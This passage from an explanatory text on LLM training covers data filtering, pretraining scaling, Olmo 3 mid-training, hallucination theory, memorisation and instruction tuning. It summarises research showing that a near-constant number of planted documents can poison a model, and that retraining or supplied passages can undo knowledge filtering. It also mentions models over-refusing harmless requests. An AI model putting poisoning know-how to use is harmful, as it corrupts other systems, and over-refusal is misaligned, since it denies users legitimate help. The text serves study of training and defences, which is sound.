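The filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous knowledge well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Filtering therefore gives much less protection if a model can find the information through search. Adding circuit breaking reduced the models' ability to use such passages, but no combination of defenses withstood both retraining and a supplied passage.

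O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data. This was not clearly better than leaving out the true version, and it often raised the models' test scores. They suspect that biology-like text helped the models guess.

Anthropic reported a smaller effect the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then trained a model whose size they described only as "medium". Its accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Since guessing scores 25 per cent, the filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. Tests of prose, code and general knowledge showed no significant drop.

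The hardest part was identifying the right documents. Chen and colleagues compared six types of classifier on artificial examples written by Claude. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, was the most accurate but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. When they used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than a model trained without filtering. They suspect this happened because real web pages differed too much from the artificial examples. They did not test whether retraining could restore the missing knowledge.

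### Does filtering work at larger scale?

Few groups can afford to train large models several times, so later experiments mostly use small models and harmless substitutes for dangerous subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens from the training data of models spanning a roughly hundredfold range of scale. This did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. At the largest scale, reaching the same performance in medicine took 7,000 times as much computation with filtering as without it.

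Other 2026 results are less encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that further training could reverse filtering with relatively few resources. Protein models learn from biological sequences instead of written language, so the result may not carry over to chatbots. *DETER* (2026) adds a training signal that works against medical knowledge, and suggests that filtering may usefully complement this signal in larger models, which might have room to learn the knowledge anyway. Its largest model has about 1 billion parameters, and it cautions that its trends may not hold for larger models or truly hazardous subjects.

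Larger models might also reconstruct what a filter removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that models can infer general facts from scattered information, and raises the question of whether models that learn more from each example will need more extensive filtering. Rathi and Radford's result suggests the opposite, but it concerns medicine, a broad subject with a recognisable vocabulary, and a narrow topic might be harder to isolate.

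A stricter filter would leave fewer clues but would remove more useful text. A model with no medical knowledge could not answer the question about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets unless someone supplied the leaflet. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a way around this trade-off. The method keeps sensitive text in the training data but steers what the model learns from it into a designated set of parameters, which the developer can then remove. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the method removed knowledge of biology and did less damage to other knowledge than filtering did.

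Commercial developers give few details of what they filter. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, one of the Deep Ignorance researchers, said that companies could afford this work but reveal little about it. But OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pretraining data of its open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists filters for sexual content and personal information, and leaves detecting individual harms more specifically to future work.

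### The case for keeping some toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that reducing the amount of abusive text in a model's training data can make it harder to stop the model producing abuse later.

Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the model's internal values. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

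Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over every j other than i

Here each v is a direction of length one. At an entanglement of 0, a developer could suppress the concept without affecting the others, while at 1, suppressing it would suppress another concept equally. If the training data contains little abuse, the model's direction for toxicity may overlap with its direction for, say, frank discussion of sex or illness, so suppressing one would damage the other. More examples should help separate them.

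They first tested this on a tiny model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. As they added examples of a rare pattern, its entanglement fell towards the average for the others. They then trained models of 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 text, adding posts from the forum 4chan to make up between 0 and 25 per cent of the data. With 25 per cent 4chan, simple classifiers using the model's internal values recognised toxic text slightly more accurately.

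Models trained with 10 per cent 4chan data initially produced more abusive text than models trained without it, but later efforts to reduce toxicity worked better on them. The table compares the two groups using toxicity scores from 0 to 100. Steering adjusts a model's internal activations as it generates text to make the output less toxic.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | With 10% 4chan |
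|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Instruction tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The benefit was large for steering, moderate for DPO and very small for instruction tuning. With steering, it shrank once 4chan exceeded 10 per cent of the data. Strong steering made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering supports the method better, because it made the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, with less damage to its general ability.

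These models were trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens, under half a per cent of what Ai2 used for the larger Olmo 3. Li and colleagues say that developers should find the right proportion by experiment, and that they would recommend far less than 25 per cent. The comparison also started from unusually clean text, whereas an ordinary crawl already contains some abuse. The result is therefore better evidence against removing all abuse than for adding more.

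### Where the two findings conflict

Deep Ignorance supports removing harmful text and the 4chan experiment supports keeping some, but they concern different harms. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that a model can learn only from a small set of documents. Toxicity is a tendency, which a model can have without knowing any specialist facts. O'Brien and colleagues also tested another team's models, trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes filtering as more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

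Rathi and Radford's work supports this distinction, because they could still align their models on medical topics after removing medical text. This suggests that a model doesn't always need to know a subject to learn how to handle questions about it. The distinction remains a hypothesis because the two main experiments used different models, data and tests.

The findings conflict when a developer uses one broad filter for all harmful text. A filter strict enough to remove weapons knowledge might also remove abusive text that makes later detoxification easier. Separate filters for the two would avoid this, except in documents that contain both.

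They also conflict when a developer releases a model's weights. The 4chan data helps only if the model is then steered, and anyone who runs the model without steering gets the more toxic version. A company that keeps control of its model can make sure that it is always steered.

Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research that describes how AI systems could deceive people or cheat in training, as well as documents that encourage such behaviour. Because this would target both knowledge and tendencies, neither experiment settles whether it would help. Other researchers have instead tried adding text about well-behaved AI systems early in training.

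### Planted documents

Poisoning means deliberately planting documents in training data to give a model a behaviour that its developer did not intend. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models were trained on far more clean text. They conclude that a larger dataset does not dilute the threat in the way researchers had assumed. Their results do not establish that the pattern holds for much larger models or more complex behaviours, or that anyone has poisoned a commercial model this way.

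## Pretraining and mid-training

Once developers have filtered and mixed the text, they train the model to predict it one token at a time, trillions of times. Nearly all of a base model's knowledge comes from this training. Base models also make up facts and can reproduce parts of their training text, and both faults start at this stage.

### The objective

Training aims to reduce a number called the loss. For a text of T tokens, the loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

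L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the tokens after the bar are the ones the model has already read.

Suppose a training text reads "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure" and each word is one token. After the first four words, a model might give "pressure" a probability of 60 per cent and "sugar" 10 per cent, and divide the rest among thousands of other tokens. The loss for this prediction is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. The loss would be 3.0 if the model had given "pressure" only 5 per cent, and zero if it had given it 100 per cent. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens has a loss of about 11.5.

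The training program then calculates how much a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. These slopes together form the gradient. The program adjusts all the parameters at once, each in the direction that lowers the loss. After one step, the model might give "pressure" 60.1 per cent and "sugar" slightly less than before, because the probabilities must add up to 100. In practice, each step uses the average loss over a large batch of text. For the larger Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used batches of about 8 million tokens, which works out at somewhat under 700,000 steps. They increased the step size over the first 2,000 steps, then gradually reduced it to about a tenth of its peak.

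The formula has no term for meaning, but a model cannot reach a low loss on varied text through grammar alone. To give a high probability to the last word of "The capital of Australia is Canberra", it must have learned that fact. Predicting a sonnet requires a command of rhyme, and predicting the rest of an angry forum post requires some grasp of the writer's opinions and manner.

If a training document claims that a vaccine causes autism, the model lowers its pretraining loss by predicting that claim, just as it would by predicting a true sentence or a racist joke. It learns that some openings tend to lead to medical advice and others to conspiracy theories, but nothing in the objective favors the advice. A claim becomes more probable when it appears often in similar contexts, whether or not it is true.

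### Parameters, tokens and computation

The cost of training depends mainly on the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. A standard estimate of the arithmetic operations required is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: a multiplication and an addition to make the prediction, and about four more to calculate the gradient. For the larger Olmo 3, that comes to 6 × 32 billion parameters × 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations. Each of Ai2's processors handled 1,960 tokens a second, so 1,024 of them would have finished in about 32 days without interruptions. The run took the equivalent of 40 days on the full cluster, including crashes and other interruptions.

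With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a large model on relatively little text or a smaller one on more. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra computation into larger models. GPT-3, from the same year, was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the recommendation was skewed because Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated from the early part of training runs, before the models had converged.

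Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and reached a different answer. They described the loss with a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains however good the model is, because no one can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model grows and as it sees more data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that because the two exponents are nearly equal, at about 0.35, the loss for a fixed budget is lowest when these two terms are equal. The best ratio of tokens to parameters is then (B/A)^(1/0.35) whatever the budget, or about 20 if B is 2.85 times A.

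Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took as much computation as training Gopher, an earlier 280-billion-parameter model, on a quarter of the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

Developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because that rule minimises only the computation used in training. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for every token, so a company with many users saves money by training a smaller model for longer. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) gives the example of a developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to process 10 trillion tokens in use. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data would cut the total computation by 28 per cent. The savings matter even more when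 a developer generates many answers to each question, and *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) also finds that small models trained for longer have an advantage in this case.

According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Ai2 trained its first 7-billion-parameter OLMo on 17.5 times the Chinchilla amount of data, and Meta trained Llama 3 70B on more than 10 times. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) describe Trinity Large as having 400 billion parameters but using only 13 billion of them for any one token. The table counts only the parameters used for each token, since these determine the computation.

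| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| OLMo 7B (2024) | 7 billion | 2.46 trillion | 350 | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 210 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Olmo 3 7B (2025) | 7 billion | 5.93 trillion | 850 | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 170 | 1.06 × 10²⁴ |
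| Trinity Large (2026) | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1,300 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

Hoffmann and colleagues ran their experiments at ratios below about 100, so applying their formula to most of these models is an extrapolation. The formula also predicts only the loss, and a model with a lower loss may not be easier to tune afterwards.

### Mid-training

In mid-training, the stage after pretraining, Ai2 trained Olmo 3 with the same objective on another 100 billion tokens, less than 2 per cent of the pretraining total. Tu, Zhang and colleagues write in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) that mid-training strengthens chosen abilities while keeping enough general text to preserve the others, and note that developers use the term loosely. For example, RRV, Dineen and colleagues use it in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) for further tuning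 of a model that had already been instruction-tuned.

Ai2 saved some of its best material for this stage because a small source would have little influence among the trillions of tokens in pretraining. Questions with answers also have an outsized effect on test scores, so including them in pretraining would have made it harder to judge the other sources.

| Material in the mid-training mix | Share |
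|---|---|
| Web pages, mostly from the top tenth by quality | 27% |
| Code, half of it rewritten by a language model | 20% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 14% |
| Reasoning traces | 8% |
| Instruction data | 6% |
| Scientific PDFs | 5% |

Much of the synthetic text starts from something a person wrote. For one mathematics source, Ai2 generated 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a public test, and added solutions as computer code and as conversations. For another source, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions on academic subjects into multiple-choice questions.

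Reasoning traces are solutions that show the intermediate steps, and sometimes false starts and corrections. Ai2 had OpenAI models write some of these traces for puzzles whose answers a program could check, and kept only those that ended in a correct answer. Other traces came from existing collections, several of them written by Google's, Alibaba's or Nvidia's models. The instruction data consists of requests paired with responses, including part of the FLAN collection.

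The base model has therefore been trained on about 6 billion tokens of requests and responses before instruction tuning begins. Tu and colleagues report that even 1 per cent of such data can greatly reduce the amount of instruction tuning a model needs later. It can also improve the base model itself. Ettinger and colleagues compared two mixes of the same total length, one with the reasoning traces and instruction data and one without. Including them raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7.

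The format of this material matters too. Chat models use special tokens to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. When Ai2 included these tokens in a trial, the base model kept producing them in its answers. The grading program could no longer read those answers, so the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, fell from 49 to 0. Ai2 replaced the tokens with blank lines.

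### Choosing the data with short runs

Ai2 tested candidate sources for mid-training with short runs that it calls microanneals. In a standard microanneal, it continued training a partly trained model on a mixture of 5 billion tokens from the source and 5 billion tokens of web text. It then compared the result with that of a second run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. The second run serves as a control, since extra training on almost anything can raise scores. For mathematics, Ai2 considered 25 sources in 80 such runs and kept five.

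These runs showed that a source could improve one ability and weaken another. The Reddit questions raised the score on MMLU, the test of academic subjects, from 55.6 to 58.8, but lowered the GSM8K score from 22.4 to 21.2. In a test of the new reasoning traces, scores rose from 18.4 to 26.8 on GSM8K and from 7.9 to 19.5 on a coding benchmark, but fell from 55.2 to 53.7 on MMLU.

A data source that helps on its own may add little when combined with others, so Ai2 also tested complete mixes of 100 billion tokens in five rounds. After each run, it briefly instruction-tuned the model to see whether the improvement lasted. Between the first and last rounds, the average score before tuning rose from 49.7 to 53.1, and the average after tuning, on a different set of benchmarks, rose from 35.2 to 37.3.

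Ai2 then tried two lopsided mixes. One left out question answering and instruction data in favour of mathematics, code and reasoning. It scored 60.8 in mathematics, compared with 57.3 for the final mix, but only 69.6 on multiple-choice questions outside science, compared with 77.4. The other left out mathematics, code and reasoning. It scored 27.5 in mathematics and gained almost nothing elsewhere. The final mix is a compromise between abilities, and a developer with different priorities could reasonably choose another.

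### Extending the context window

Up to this point, Ai2 had trained Olmo 3 on sequences of 8,192 tokens, because long sequences take a lot of compute to process. A final stage extended the context window to 65,536 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on another 50 billion tokens and the larger one on 100 billion.

About a third of this text came from long scientific PDFs, and the rest from the mid-training mix. In an early trial, the reverse proportions lowered scores on ordinary short tasks by 2.5 points, while the mix Ai2 chose lowered them by 0.8. Long documents alone rarely give a model practice at gathering information from many pages, so Ai2 inserted artificial exercises into some of them. Some exercises were questions about how often a word occurred in the preceding section, and others presented scattered passages on one subject as a quiz, a debate or a dialogue with a professor.

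The extended window is less reliable when it is full. On RULER, a test of finding and counting items in long inputs, the larger model scored 94.6 with 8,000 tokens and 79.7 with 65,000.

The next table gives both models' scores at the end of each stage. The mathematics score combines three tests, including MATH and GSM8K.

| After | 7B: mathematics | 7B: code | 32B: mathematics | 32B: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
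| Pretraining | 23.5 | 19.8 | 48.4 | 29.8 |
| Mid-training | 59.8 | 31.9 | 69.7 | 39.7 |
| Long-context extension | 54.4 | 30.6 | 61.4 | 39.7 |

After mid-training, the small model scored higher than the large model had before mid-training, although pretraining the large model had taken four times as much computation. Part of the gain in mathematics probably came from training on similar problems, since Ai2 based some of its synthetic data on the MATH training set and designed another source to raise scores on GSM8K. Both models lost some of that gain in the extension stage, when mathematics scores fell by 5.4 points for the small model and 8.3 for the large one, probably because long documents had replaced a third of the mid-training material.

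The mid-training score for the large model comes from two models merged into one. Ai2 ran the stage twice with different random settings and averaged the parameters of the resulting models. The merged model scored 69.7 in mathematics, while the separate runs scored 66.8 and 65.4.

### Why base models make things up

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

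Models copy some false statements from their training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model would produce others even if every sentence it had read were true. Their proof compares writing a true statement with the easier task of recognising one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test if its probabilities serve as judgements: a statement counts as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability, set at one divided by the number of possible errors. The rate at which the model produces errors when writing then has a lower limit:

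error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

A question about a person's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is only about 0.005 (2/364). If the model misjudged 20 per cent of the statements, its own answers would have an error rate of at least 39 per cent minus δ.

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days when she forecasts a 70 per cent chance. The requirement here is weaker, that statements above the probability threshold make up the same share of the model's own output as of the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining. If it were large, simply scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down would lower the model's loss, and training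 would already have made that change.

This explains why a base model doesn't just output "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. It produces that phrase about as often as its training text does, and people who write about someone's birthday usually give the date. If the model has not learned which date is right, spreading its probability over many dates keeps its loss low, so a randomly sampled date will usually be wrong.

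Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific limit for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern a model could use to work them out. The error rate should be at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how many items in the population remain unseen. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The full formula also subtracts δ and corrections that come to about 2 percentage points with 100 million training examples.

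The result assumes that the facts are arbitrary, that wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones, and that the model is calibrated. Kalai and Vempala (2023) published an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, where they pointed out that their analysis gave no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes in arithmetic or to invent facts that usually appear more than once in its training data, such as the titles of books and articles. This is a substantial gap because false references are among the most troublesome hallucinations.

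The 2025 paper attributes some of these cases instead to the model being bad at the task. For instance, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model reads tokens rather than letters, which makes counting letters difficult. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

Others, including Xu and colleagues (2024), have argued that hallucination is inevitable in any language model. Kalai and colleagues disagree, because a program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Such a program would not be calibrated and would be a poor model of ordinary text, so their theorem limits base models but not finished assistants. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it.

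Finished assistants still make things up, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Under such marking, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". They suggest stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer would lose 9 points and a right one would gain 1, so guessing would raise a model's expected score only if it was more than 90 per cent sure. The theorem about pretraining doesn't establish this claim about incentives.

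### Memorised text

Repetition in the training data makes a model more reliable about facts but also more likely to reproduce whole passages of that data. This is a problem when a passage is under copyright or contains someone's address. A model can lower its loss on ordinary sentences by learning general patterns, but no general pattern predicts a telephone number, so the model can predict the number well only by memorizing it.

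*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce more of their training text when they are larger, when a passage occurs more often in the data, and when the prompt supplies a longer opening from the passage. Removing duplicates therefore protects privacy as well as saving computation. Ai2 reintroduced some repetition by using its highest-quality pages up to seven times.

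In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) measured how much of each book the models had memorised. The amount varied greatly between models and between books. Even the largest models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few very famous ones almost completely.

Timing may matter too, since models seem to memorise most near the end of training, where Ai2 concentrated its removal of test questions. Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training with and without those questions. Leaving them in raised scores on several tests, including the reading tests DROP and SQuAD. But the model scored higher on GSM8K without them, even though the entire test had leaked into the data. One explanation is that the leaked copies used a different format from the test itself. The higher scores on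 the other tests don't necessarily reflect memorised answers, because Ai2 also removed practice questions, including more than 60,000 for DROP, so the model trained without them had less practice at that kind of task.

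## Supervised instruction tuning

In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer continues training the base model on requests paired with good responses. The model still learns by predicting the next token.

### One example and its loss

Software first joins each request and response into a single sequence, with special tokens marking each speaker's turn. The table shows the parts of an invented sequence for the question about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets.

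| Part of the sequence | Tokens | Counted in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A marker that opens the system prompt, then the operator's instructions | 25 | No |
| A marker that opens the user's turn, then the question | 15 | No |
| A marker that opens the assistant's turn | 1 | No |
| The answer | 60 | Yes |
| A marker that ends the turn | 1 | Yes |

The model reads all 102 tokens, but the loss covers only the 61 that it would have to produce itself when in use:

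L = −(1/|R|) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over every position t in R

R is the set of positions in the response, and |R| is the number of those positions, here 61. Pretraining on the same text would average the loss over every position, whereas here the positions outside the response are left out, which is called masking. Without masking, the model would also learn to write patients' questions. The masked tokens still affect training, because the model uses them to predict the response and each training step adjusts how it uses them. R includes the end marker so that the model learns when to stop.

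Instruction tuning differs from pretraining only in the data, the mask and settings such as the batch size. Ettinger and colleagues used batches of about 4 million tokens for the larger Olmo 3 Think, half the pretraining size, and went through the examples twice.

As in pretraining, the formula has no term for truth, so a lot depends on who writes the responses.

### Who writes the answers

FLAN's developers rewrote academic datasets as instructions, and OpenAI paid contractors to write answers for InstructGPT. Developers still use some of this material; about 90,000 of Olmo 3 Instruct's examples come from FLAN. But in the projects that publish their data, other language models now write most of the responses.

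For Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 took prompts from public datasets, including questions that people had typed into ChatGPT. It used QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, to generate most of the solutions in mathematics and code, and DeepSeek R1 to generate answers to the chat and safety prompts. For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ai2 replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1.

AMALIA, an open model for European Portuguese, relies on other models in much the same way. In *AMALIA Technical Report*, Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues (2026) describe generating Portuguese answers with Google's Gemma 3 27B, which they considered the best open model for European Portuguese. The two sets they compiled by hand contain 356 examples and about 0.002 per cent of the tokens.

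Ai2's two sets are similar in size but differ in content.

| Type of example | Think (32B) | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 42.5% | 17.4% |
| Code | 29.7% | 15.3% |
| Chat and precise instructions | 19.5% | 20.7% |
| Logic and reasoning puzzles | none listed | 21.9% |
| Use of tools such as web search | none listed | 10.6% |
| Safety | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| Multilingual | 4.3% | 4.6% |
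| Other | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| Number of examples | 2.25 million | 2.15 million |

The Think examples include long reasoning traces and are on average about 13 times as long as the Instruct ones, a large difference that the example counts don't reflect. Many Think examples also share a prompt. The largest mathematics source has 16 different solutions to each problem, so its 753,000 examples cover only about 50,000 problems.

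Ai2 checked responses automatically where it could. It ran Python solutions against tests written by GPT-4.1, and checked that responses to prompts with precise instructions followed them. It also removed unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition, and requests for images, which Olmo cannot produce. Most filters removed at most 1 per cent of a dataset. No comparable check exists for ordinary advice, so a mistake about a drug such as ibuprofen could easily get through.

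To choose the mix, Ai2 trained its previous model, OLMo 2, on a base set of 100,000 examples plus up to 100,000 more of one type at a time. Adding one set of precise instructions raised the score on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, from 35.7 to 70.4, but lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 25.0. Every dataset helped on at least one test, so Ai2 kept at least some of each.

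### Does this stage teach form or ability?

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it what style and format to use with people. They named this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is right, a small number of examples should be enough for the later training.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples of requests paired with responses. Of these, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, and 50 from an existing instruction dataset. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted the requests to vary but the responses to share the style of a helpful assistant.

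Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, and as DaVinci003's, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65 per cent. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA model of the same size tuned on the 52,000 examples of Alpaca, a dataset written by an OpenAI model. In a separate test on a smaller LLaMA, filtering 2,000 Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale.

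*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) provides further support. It compared base models with tuned versions of the same models and found that both usually ranked the same token first. Most of the differences were in stylistic wording, such as linking phrases and safety disclaimers.

But people can prefer an answer for its style even when it is wrong. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned one copy of Meta's Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems from the GSM8K training set. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 per cent of the GSM8K test problems and the mathematics copy 46.5 per cent. They then had GPT-4o compare the two sets of answers, using the instructions Zhou and colleagues had given their judges. GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4 per cent of the time and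 the mathematics copy's 0.24 per cent.

Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the mistakes models made after different amounts of tuning. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full 7,500. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. Under this law, each tenfold increase in examples multiplies accuracy by the same factor. But the training and test problems came from the same dataset, so part of the gain may come from practice at one type of problem. The model may also have been learning to apply an ability it already had.

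Ai2's Think tuning set contains about 45 billion tokens, compared with LIMA's 750,000. The table gives the 32-billion-parameter models' scores after instruction tuning alone.

| Test | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 95.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 66.2 | 8.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 35.4 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 83.9 | 87.7 |
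| MMLU (academic subjects) | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Safety tests | 64.8 | 92.1 |

Both models share a base model but differ by 58 points on AIME and only 6 on MMLU, which depends more on knowledge. The small MMLU gap fits the view that tuning adds few facts. The AIME gap is harder to interpret because the Think model writes out long reasoning before it answers. Writing out reasoning could count as a format that lets the model use abilities it already had, or as an ability in itself.

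One of Ai2's experiments helps to separate the two. The institute trained a 7-billion-parameter Instruct model twice, once in the usual way and once starting from a model already trained on the Think examples. The second version scored 65.9 on MATH, compared with 60.3 for the first, and 34.4 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 29.7. Its chat score hardly changed. Ettinger and colleagues found no trace of the long reasoning in its answers, so the model kept some of the benefit of the Think examples without their format.

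Small datasets can produce large gains in reasoning. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tuned an Alibaba model on 1,000 problems with reasoning traces and made it reason for longer when answering. The tuned model outperformed OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. But Alibaba had already post-trained the model, so the 1,000 examples may have drawn out an ability it had learned from much more data. The hypothesis describes tone and layout well, but it probably understates what millions of worked solutions can add.

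### Tuning on unfamiliar facts

If pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge, some tuning examples will contain facts that the model never learned. To test the effect of these examples, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked a Google model factual questions before tuning and sorted the questions by whether it could ever answer them correctly. They then tuned it on known and unknown facts in different proportions.

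The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including some it could have answered from its existing knowledge. Stopping training early avoided much of the damage, because by then the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones.

A likely explanation is that these examples train the model to state things its parameters don't support, as well as teaching it the facts themselves. If the training data gives the launch year of an obscure drug and nothing in the model's parameters favours that year, the loss still falls as the model makes the year more probable. A base model that lacks a date spreads its probability over many dates, whereas this kind of tuning rewards it for giving one confidently.

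Raghavendra and colleagues are more positive about adding knowledge after pretraining. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended and wrote questions that required combining each event with another fact. They report that a model first tuned on multi-step questions was much better than the base model at learning and using the new events. The two findings are compatible, since a model can learn to use new facts while becoming less reliable about old ones.

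The problem is more likely when a large model writes the answers for a small one, because the large model has learned facts that the small one hasn't. A developer can test the base model first and replace training answers it has no basis for with "I don't know." Alternatively, the developer can put the relevant document in the prompt, so that the model learns to answer from that text.

### Safe answers and refusals

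Developers teach safe behaviour at this stage by adding harmful requests to the training data, paired with refusals or safe answers. A refusal might explain why the model won't help and suggest an alternative. Zhou and colleagues included just 13 such examples in LIMA's training set. LIMA then responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to respond unsafely when that intent was implicit.

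In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3 per cent of the tuning data, made LLaMA models substantially safer with little effect on their scores on standard tests of ability. Adding too many such examples made the models refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, which is called over-refusal.

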